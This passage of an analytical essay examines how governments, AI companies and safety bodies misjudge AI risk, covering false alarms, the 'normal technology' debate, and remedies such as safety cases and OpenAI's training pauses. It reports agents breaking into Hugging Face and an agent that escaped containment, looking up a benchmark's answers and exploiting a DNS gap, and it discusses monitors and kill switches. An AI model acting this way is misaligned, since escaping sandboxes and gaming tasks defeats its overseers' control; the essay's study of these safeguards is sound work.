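| Information management: controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: policymakers defer to prestigious firms | 7 |
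| Media capture | 7 |

The counts come from only seventeen people, and they measure what experts worry about, not how much influence each channel has or whether policy would have been different without it. Lobbying's second place is still notable, since a company that gets officials to spend a year discussing one danger may not need to lobby about the others. Wei and colleagues accept that industry participation is an important part of making policy. This makes the channels hard to police, because a briefing from a company's engineers can be the best information a minister gets and also a form of information management.

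People who move between government and industry bring expertise, but also conflicts of interest. In September 2026, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He also chaired ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford had resigned as chair by the time of the reply. The episode is weak evidence of capture, because Onwurah did not allege misconduct and ARIA doesn't regulate AI companies, but it does show how small the pool of senior people is.

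A dispute over METR's findings is a much purer case of dependence. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on the company's acceleration. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Writing on its behalf, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the withheld material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), replying the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, pointed out that a fear of helping competitors is no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

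Byrne's committee is not captured. It knows what evidence it wants and has asked for it twice, but a week before that deadline it had only what Anthropic had agreed to publish. The House committee that investigated Boeing got 600,000 pages of documents, but it began investigating only after both planes had crashed.

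## False alarms, overreaction and the limits of the analogy

Congress investigated the 737 MAX because two of the planes had crashed. Aircraft that fly safely rarely get such a detailed investigation, so anyone who learns about institutions from these inquiries will read mostly about institutions that failed.

The argument that AI's overseers will repeat those failures has three premises:

1. Mechanisms such as information filters and production pressure led established organisations to misjudge changes in their own fields.
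2. The organisations that build and oversee AI share the features that made those mechanisms work.
3. Nothing about AI or its overseers offsets the mechanisms.

If all three are true, the overseers will probably misjudge AI too, and probably by expecting or doing too little, since that was the mistake in nearly all the historical cases.

### Disasters as a sample

Suppose 1,000 organisations handle dangerous technology, and 800 of them work under heavy production pressure. Over ten years, 16 of the 800 have a disaster, and so do 4 of the other 200. The disaster rate is 2% in both groups, so the pressure made no difference. But a researcher who studies only the 20 disasters will find production pressure in 16 of them, and could blame the pressure.

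Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but can't show how often those mechanisms end in failure. The Federal Reserve's transcripts have a similar limitation, because researchers turned to them knowing that a crisis had followed.

This problem affects the business studies less. Henderson and Clark covered every product development project in their industry, including the successful ones. Experts found Christensen's full pattern in only 7 of 77 cases. The first premise is therefore true in that these mechanisms can mislead capable organisations, but nobody knows how often they do.

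### How many alarms were false

A fairer test would start from warnings and count how many proved right. The European Environment Agency invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution for its first collection of ignored warnings, in 2001, but received no suitable ones. For the 2013 sequel, Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and found 88 that critics of regulation or other writers had called false alarms.

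They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there. To decide, they looked first at reviews by international panels, then at national agencies, and then at the research literature. Their list sorts the 88 cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
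| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, which is a somewhat stronger claim than their figures support. The four false alarms came from cases that people had already complained were false alarms, so they are weak evidence of how many regulations or warnings are mistaken. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Among the 64 cases classed as real, unsettled or false, it is 6% if all the unsettled risks are real and 56% if none is.

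The definition also leaves out some alarms that did harm. No government restricted the MMR vaccine, so the scare linking it to autism doesn't count, although it led fewer British parents to have their children vaccinated. That exclusion makes sense in a study of overregulation but less sense for AI, where a company or a frightened public may act before any regulator does.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the original version of the study for calling many highly uncertain risks "real". For example, the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements and assumed that children swallowed contaminated soil. Such criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

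Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, came closer to sampling warnings. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in *Resources*, he took 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list that another researcher had published in the 1970s. With decades of further evidence, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so 42% were false. The list included only controversies prominent enough for someone to record, and Mazur had to make difficult judgements, but the result suggests that false alarms are not rare.

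Mazur also found that valid warnings usually differed from false alarms from the start. They more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from an official or a campaign group, and more often appeared when there were few other scares in the news. Heavy publicity was not related to whether a warning proved valid.

AI warnings are hard to classify by this guide. Many come from companies that do serious research and also sell the product, and they usually come alongside other warnings. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one surge of alarm a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. Sinha traces the September 2026 surge to the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". A documented break-in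 is better evidence than a resignation statement, but neither Mazur's pattern nor the publicity can show whether Coxon is right. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT would also have scored badly, because she wrote as a journalist at a time when other scares were in the news.

### Swine flu in 1976

The best-documented of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic followed, and in December officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By then, about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

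Experience had misled the health officials, much as it misled Kasper's engineers, but it made them too alarmed. They had learned to hurry because in 1957 they had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses when a flu pandemic arrived, and in 1968 they had recognised a new strain too late. The outbreak also fitted popular theories about when epidemics return, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing an epidemic.

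Still, the decision was not obviously wrong. The 1968 pandemic, the milder of the two, had cost the country about $3.9 billion in deaths, illness and lost work. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%, or above 7% if the vaccine could have prevented only half of the loss. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew, so a false alarm in their sense is not always an error.

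The officials did ignore a suggestion from one member of the advisory committee to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The minutes show almost no discussion of the idea. The head of the disease-control agency and a few others apparently discussed it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long. They may have been right, but by the time the programme started, studies of volunteers and monkeys had suggested that the virus was mild, and a stockpile would have let officials use that information.

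### Organisations founded to expect drastic change

The second premise is that AI's overseers share the relevant features of the earlier incumbents. This fits governments better than AI companies. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had made the 737 for five decades, whereas Barkett and colleagues describe the leading AI companies as adolescents, none of them much more than a decade old. Several were also founded on the belief that AI would transform the world, and AI safety bodies exist because people expected new dangers. An information filter in such an organisation might exaggerate signs of drastic change instead of screening them out.

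OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model, may be an example. In February 2019 the company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It then released larger versions in May, August and November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that staging the release gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

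Many researchers accused the company of creating hype and making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly approved. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the main purpose was to set a precedent, because the field had no examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would one day need them.

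When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but nobody had caught them doing it. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the full model had not been public, although a version half the size had been available since August. People rated the smaller version's writing almost as credible, at 6.72 out of 10 compared with 6.91 for the full model.

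GPT-2 was therefore probably a false alarm. It did little harm, because it delayed the model by only nine months and several outsiders managed to copy it in whole or in part. We also can't conclude from this case that OpenAI's judgement was biased towards alarm, because calling a product dangerous also advertises it.

Seven years later, OpenAI erred in the other direction when it let a test continue after a security alert, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Evidently a company can worry about AI in general and still miss a particular warning. AI safety bodies aren't always alarmist either. In its review of Anthropic, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, although a more frightening verdict would have attracted more attention.

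This also bears on the third premise, that nothing offsets the mechanisms. Self-awareness is the most obvious thing that might. Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI safety know far more about these risks than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator did at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness isn't enough while the organisational structures stay the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. In 2026, awareness did not stop OpenAI's agents, but Anthropic found the gap in its own safety training. The third premise is too strong. A weaker version, that awareness offsets the mechanisms only some of the time, supports only a weaker conclusion.

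### AI as a normal technology

Some researchers think the greater danger is that institutions will overreact. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for this. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually because people had to turn inventions into useful products and then reorganise their work around them. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly.

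In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduce the argument to the claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to influence the outcome between a laboratory advance and its effects. They add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane. They think social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. Their examples are the use of AI to manipulate elections, which was widely predicted but which they say did not happen, and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users, which surprised most observers.

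Because of that unpredictability, they favor a policy of resilience. A resilient society can absorb and recover from harm it failed to predict or prevent. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because these would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the most cautious users, while the boldest ones set the pace. Hospitals might take years to adopt a tool that predicts sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often with little involvement from their institutions. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies in particular are skilled, lightly regulated and eager to use AI in their own research.

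The two sides also disagree about whether the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly developers could gather experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that AI learns slowly because it needs more data than a person does, and that researchers can reduce that need.

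The underlying disagreement is about feedback. If AI can speed up AI research, better models produce still better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects this process to overcome the other limits within two to ten years of its reply. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits lie outside the model, so improving the model can't remove them. For instance, they would not expect a brilliant AI to shorten a five-year clinical trial unless regulators changed how trials work.

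### Which claims the events of 2026 bear on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists points on which the two camps agree. Both thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, even on ARC-AGI-3. The perfect score in November 2026 was therefore consistent with both views. Institutions misread the dispute when they treat every new record as evidence for one camp.

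Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. They were wrong about mathematics by September 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The error doesn't refute either camp, since both made it, but it suggests that progress is closer to what the faster camp expects. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a proof can be checked line by line, whereas most science requires experiments in the world.

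METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, bears more directly on recursive self-improvement. In their joint statement with the other camp, Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if that process was achieved. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Both findings can be right. Their implications for recursive self-improvement depend on how much of AI research consists of tasks with a clear measure of success, which nobody has settled.

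The break-in at Hugging Face is the hardest event to reconcile with the normal-technology view, because it happened during a test, before any release. If risks arise only at deployment, it should not have happened. Defenders of the view could say that giving an agent a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that a properly isolated network, a limit external to the model, would have prevented the harm. That is a fair answer, but it means that some of the most important decisions are made in the laboratory, where outsiders have little influence.

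The claim about slow adoption has held up better. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, argues that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP by late 2026 also seem to have been right. Slow adoption would protect the labour market from a sudden shock, but it gives much less protection against an agent escaping from a test, because a single user is enough for that to happen.

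*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) describes the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. Narayanan is candid about this condition, but it makes the framework less useful to an institution that needs to know whether a discontinuity is coming. Whatever the answer, both camps want independent audits, more technical expertise in government and a bar on current AI controlling critical systems autonomously, and both think a secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous.

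### When a precaution is worth its cost

An institution that can't tell which camp is right can still decide what to do. If a precaution would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*, and it costs *C*, then:

$$\text{act if } p \times L > C, \quad \text{or equivalently if } p > \frac{C}{L}$$

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 50, the threshold is 2%.

Overconfidence in either direction can do a lot of damage here. Recall the two groups of forecasters who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12% and 20%. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that they gave the same figures for the loss of 50. The table shows the most that a government should pay to prevent it, depending on whom it believes:

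| Whom the government believes | Probability | Most it should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sceptics | 0.12% | 0.06 |
| The sceptics, with 90% confidence | 2.1% | 1.05 |
| Only the worried group | 20% | 10 |

A government that is 90% confident in the sceptics should still buy the precaution at a cost of 1, because the protection is worth 1.05 to it given its uncertainty. It would make a mistake if it treated the disagreement as settled in either direction. If it dismissed the worried group altogether, it would refuse to pay even 0.1, and if it fully adopted that group's view, it would pay up to 10.

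The formula applies only if the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fifth, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%, and the government above should not buy it. The cost also has to include any harm the precaution does, such as illness from a vaccine or, for AI, the loss of useful products. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

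The rule is much less helpful for enormous losses. If the loss is 50 million times the cost of the precaution, the threshold is one in 50 million, and nobody can tell a danger that likely from one ten times less likely. Anyone relying on the formula alone could justify almost any measure by describing a bad enough outcome. For such losses, it makes more sense to compare precautions with each other than to test each one against the threshold, and to start with those that would be worth having even if AI proved to be a normal technology.

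### Washington in the autumn of 2026

A government can err in both directions within weeks. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (Associated Press, September 2026). About a week later, he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sinha describes the speech as an attempt to rebrand the technology.

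On 4 October the president announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, Washington Examiner, October 2026). By early November he didn't mind guardrails, as long as the country stayed close to China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations...*, Bloomberg, November 2026).

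These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can think that human extinction is a fantasy and that AI-assisted hacking is a serious problem. A president's speeches are also an unreliable guide to what officials believe. But a government that took each statement as its estimate of the danger would have had no reason to prepare in mid-September and good reason to three weeks later. The public record doesn't show what new evidence, if any, explains the change.

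The president was much more consistent about the cost of acting. In September he described AI as a race that one side would win, and in November he still feared that guardrails could leave the United States behind. In the decision rule's terms, his estimate of *p* seemed to change a great deal while his estimate of *C* stayed high. In that case, even sincere alarm may lead to little regulation.

His administration's actions did not closely match his rhetoric either. It had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, three months before he called the fear of AI a hoax.

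## Remedies inside AI companies and safety bodies

AI companies and the bodies that test their models can reorganise themselves without waiting for a government to decide its position, but choosing a remedy that fits the error is hard. A team that mistakes an agent for office software won't use its power to halt the agent, and an engineer who already sees the danger gains little from an exercise in imagining dangers. Most remedies also delay a product or take money from it, so companies have to keep to them even when a rival is about to release something better.

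### Separate units for new work

Christensen's remedy for the disk drive makers was to take the new product away from the managers who kept turning it down and give it to a separate company whose customers already wanted it, and which was small enough to value a modest order. His favourite example was Quantum, a leading maker of 8-inch drives that missed the move to 5.25 inches. In 1984 some of its employees left to build a 3.5-inch drive for personal computers, and Quantum financed them in return for 80% of the new company. When sales of its old drives collapsed, Quantum bought the rest of the new company and put that company's people in charge. By 1994 Quantum was shipping more drives than any other manufacturer.

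Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, in *The Ambidextrous Organization* (Harvard Business Review, 2004), thought a clean break went too far, because the new unit then loses its parent's money and skills. They compared 35 attempts by established businesses to launch a breakthrough innovation:

| Design | Where the new work sits | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter produced real innovations |
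| Cross-functional team | Inside the company but outside its usual chain of command | 9 | None did |
| Unsupported team | Outside both | 4 | None did |
| Ambidextrous | In a separate unit whose head answers to the senior executives | 15 | More than 90% met their goals |

The gap is large, but some of the groups are tiny. Even if unsupported teams succeeded 40% of the time, all four in a group of four would fail 13% of the time. Executives who set up an ambidextrous unit may also have already cared more about the project. Better evidence comes from eight projects that switched to the ambidextrous design partway through. Seven of them then improved substantially, though projects in trouble often improve whatever their managers change.

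A safety team would need both parts of this design, separation from the product teams and a leader who sits among the executives. Separation gives the team engineers and computing power that a product manager can't borrow before a launch. It also frees the team from habits formed around the last product, such as checking what a model writes and neglecting what it does. But a separate team will know things the product teams don't and may fail to pass them on, so its head needs a place among the executives. OpenAI's missed warning about its agents' message board in May 2026 was a failure of this kind.

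The analogy is weakest on funding. Quantum's offshoot sold drives, whereas a safety team has no customers and depends on what executives allot it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. By May 2024 the team's two leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. Fortune reported at the time, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received its share. This is only one case, but it comes close to a direct test, and the promised safety budget did not survive competition.

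Safety spending may be better protected if other work can't proceed without it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If a training run can't start without monitoring, nobody has to defend that 20% at budget time. Anyone who wanted to use that computing for something else would have to change the rule, which is easier to notice than a budget cut.

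### Organised dissent

Information filters and shared assumptions need different remedies, because a well-funded team can still agree on the wrong thing. The cheapest is the pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in Harvard Business Review in 2007. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down why. A company about to release an AI agent might suppose that six months later the agent has wiped a hospital's records. People who would otherwise hesitate to criticise the plan can do so more easily, because the exercise asks them to. Barkett and colleagues recommend pre-mortems to guard against false assurance, because they make a team state which risks it has been silently accepting.

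Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. But the experiments behind that figure, which Deborah Mitchell and colleagues published in 1989, mostly measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind, and didn't establish that the reasons were right. In a later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people who held a pre-mortem on a university's plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who listed pros and cons. That helps if the plan was bad, but the experiment couldn't show whether it was.

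Another option is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and colleagues compared this with real disagreement in experiments published in 2001. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups with someone playing the part, even when the group knew that the person playing the part agreed with it. In a companion study, the devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

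Assigned dissent probably does some good. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that groups given a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply received an expert's recommendation. This is compatible with the finding that sincere dissent works better than assigned dissent, since assigned dissent could still be better than none. A company with real dissenters should therefore protect them before assigning the role to others.

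The engineers at Morton Thiokol sincerely feared that *Challenger*'s seals would fail, but their sincerity wasn't enough. In all three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed the proper process in overruling them. The researchers propose that every safety objection be documented, get a written answer, and go to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. Such a rule might have got Susan Bies an answer at the Federal Reserve, where the meeting broke for coffee instead. Following the rule takes a few hours, so it would probably survive commercial pressure, but it could easily become a form that managers fill in after they've decided.

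A red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, has an advantage over any debater because it doesn't need to persuade anyone. If it gets an agent onto the internet, it has proved that this is possible. If it finds nothing, the result is much less conclusive. OpenAI red-teamed its research environments in August 2026, and in September an agent in an ordinary training run found a way out. Red teams ought to be most useful for finding dangers nobody has listed yet, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks scored near zero on commitments to look for them.

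### A safety authority that can say no

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and NASA had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused.

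The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. This was meant to counter production pressure by preventing managers with launch dates to meet from waiving requirements.

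NASA created the authority under its chief engineer, but after Michael Griffin became administrator, it soon moved much of the work back to engineering managers at its field centres. The clearest test of the reform came in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both declared the next shuttle "no-go" because foam might still come off the tank. Griffin overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could wait for rescue at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well.

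One safe flight is weak evidence of who was right, but the process had improved. In 1986 the senior officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected to it. In 2006 the objection reached NASA's leadership, and one named person took responsibility for rejecting it. But NASA never had a safety authority that its administrator couldn't overrule.

OpenAI's arrangement is formally similar. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. But the group consists of leaders from across the company, so it is less separate from the business than the Columbia board wanted. Other companies often lack this structure. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company 0% for having an executive in charge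 of risk, though Anthropic scored 75%. They also found it unclear who could veto a decision. Those scores date from 2025, before the incidents that led several organisations to rewrite their rules.

Companies could fix this more easily than most of their other weaknesses. The median framework scored 20% on governance, but one that copied the best practices in the industry would score 75%. On risk analysis, which needs science that doesn't exist yet, such a framework would score only 39%.

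Whoever can replace the head of safety can usually get a different decision when safety becomes expensive, whatever the formal reporting lines. Anthropic has a trust that is meant to take a longer view than its shareholders, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Public safety bodies have no product to ship, but they can still be under pressure to finish tests. The UK AI Security Institute could therefore give someone outside the testing team the power to refuse an agent internet access.

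### Positive evidence before each step

A safety case requires whoever wants to go ahead to give a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Before the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof had shifted to the people who wanted to delay. Staged release can also keep that burden on those who want to proceed, but only if the default is to wait at each stage until there is evidence that the next one is safe. Barkett and colleagues point out that a company which moves to the next stage unless someone finds a fault repeats NASA's mistake at each step.

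Who has the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company reviews 100 releases, and the evidence indicates that 70 are safe and 5 are dangerous but is inconclusive for the other 25. The company will approve 95 releases if critics have to prove danger, but only 70 if developers have to prove safety. If 2 of the 25 unclear releases are dangerous, the stricter rule stops both but also delays 23 harmless products. Those delays will create commercial pressure to relax the rule, and they will be far more visible than the two accidents it prevented.

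OpenAI has accepted the principle for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

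Eight days earlier, one of OpenAI's safety cases had partly failed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried to reach other search engines and failed. It then guessed that the task came from a known benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's data from the stored copy and looked for the answer there. It also found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used that gap to query a public chatbot.

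The safety case had rested on two assumptions: that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. An escape goes unnoticed only if both fail:

$$P(\text{unnoticed escape}) = P(\text{escape}) \times P(\text{monitoring misses it, given an escape})$$

The first assumption was false, but the second held. Because OpenAI had written both down, it also knew what to do next. Without the first assumption, the case no longer supported the training, so OpenAI stopped training. In July, staff had no such written argument for the tests and had let them resume after a similar discovery.

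The second probability is the weak point, because a model capable enough to find a hole in the network might also be better at hiding from the monitor. A safety case that multiplies the two probabilities as if they were independent will look much stronger than it is.

### OpenAI's pauses and its November rules

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, for different reasons. The first pause, announced on 18 August, followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

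The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader, covering all training, evaluation and use of tools by the most capable models. It is also better evidence that the company had changed, because OpenAI's own monitoring caught the escape in September and the company published an account of it, whereas the August pause came after a public embarrassment. OpenAI also abandoned training the model involved, even though the training was already penalising the behaviour correctly.

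Stopping the agent still took too long. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In September the monitor caught the agent within 15 minutes and a person started investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

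OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the rules that came of all this. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives a detailed account. A model passes through three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Containment and monitoring |
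| Internal use | The internet, staff messages and the company's source code | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Many outside users and their systems | Good behaviour, filters and investigation afterwards |

If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or delay a release. A model that reaches the internet during research now triggers an automatic stop, so nobody has to persuade anyone first. A central system can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it.

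These rules close a gap that critics had pointed out long before. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that tests just before release don't address misbehavior during training or use by the company's own staff. The 2025 framework had required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and what counted as Critical was open to dispute. After the July break-in, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) quoted one expert who thought it unclear whether the attack met the framework's wording, which referred to exploits "of all severity levels". The new rules restrict every frontier model in research, so safeguards depend less on deciding in time whether a model is Critical.

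OpenAI still decides whether its own evidence is good enough. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage but doesn't have to, and "may" is the kind of word that has made other frameworks hard to enforce. (Checking such decisions from outside is a job for auditors and governments.)

The pauses show that a company can stop valuable work while its rivals continue. OpenAI says the new security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic saw no need to follow, saying its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. But both of OpenAI's pauses were short, so they don't show whether it would hold back for six months. OpenAI itself seems doubtful. On 30 November it argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and it called for shared limits that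 no company would pass without showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass it.

### Acting on expected capability

All of these remedies can still come too late if a company waits for a danger to show up in its measurements. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. Under the policy, an observed or expected doubling is enough.

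The day before, Anthropic had said in a document on its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. A company that only tested models one at a time could miss a change in the pace of research.

Acting on expected changes before they can be measured makes up for some of the slowness in AI forecasts. Suppose the pace of progress doubles in January, a company needs four months to measure this reliably, and its safeguards take six months to build. If the company waits for the measurement, the safeguards will be ready in November. By then, its models will have made as much progress since January as they would have made in 20 months at the old pace. If the company had expected the doubling five months ahead and started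 work at once, the safeguards would be ready in February, only a month late.

The rule may well have been triggered in this case only because it covers expected as well as observed doublings. By METR's central estimates, AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, so a rule that required an observed doubling might not have been triggered yet. OpenAI similarly tightened its monitoring on 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had them. If Astra had turned out to be harmless, those 25 days of extra monitoring would have been a small burden.

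The remedy depends on the accuracy of the forecast. A rule that relied on outside forecasters would probably trigger safeguards too late. One that relies on the heads of AI companies is more likely to trigger them too early, which does less harm when the safeguards are inexpensive. I worry more about the discretion this gives companies. A company that can declare a threshold met based on its own expectations can also decide that it doesn't expect anything yet, and outsiders can't check a forecast built on private data.

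Anthropic's statement did the company little commercial harm and may even have helped it. Mowshowitz describes AI that speeds up AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors would therefore take news that research is about to run twice as fast as a sign that the plan is working. Acting on that news would cost Anthropic more than announcing it. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will let evaluators work inside its offices but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

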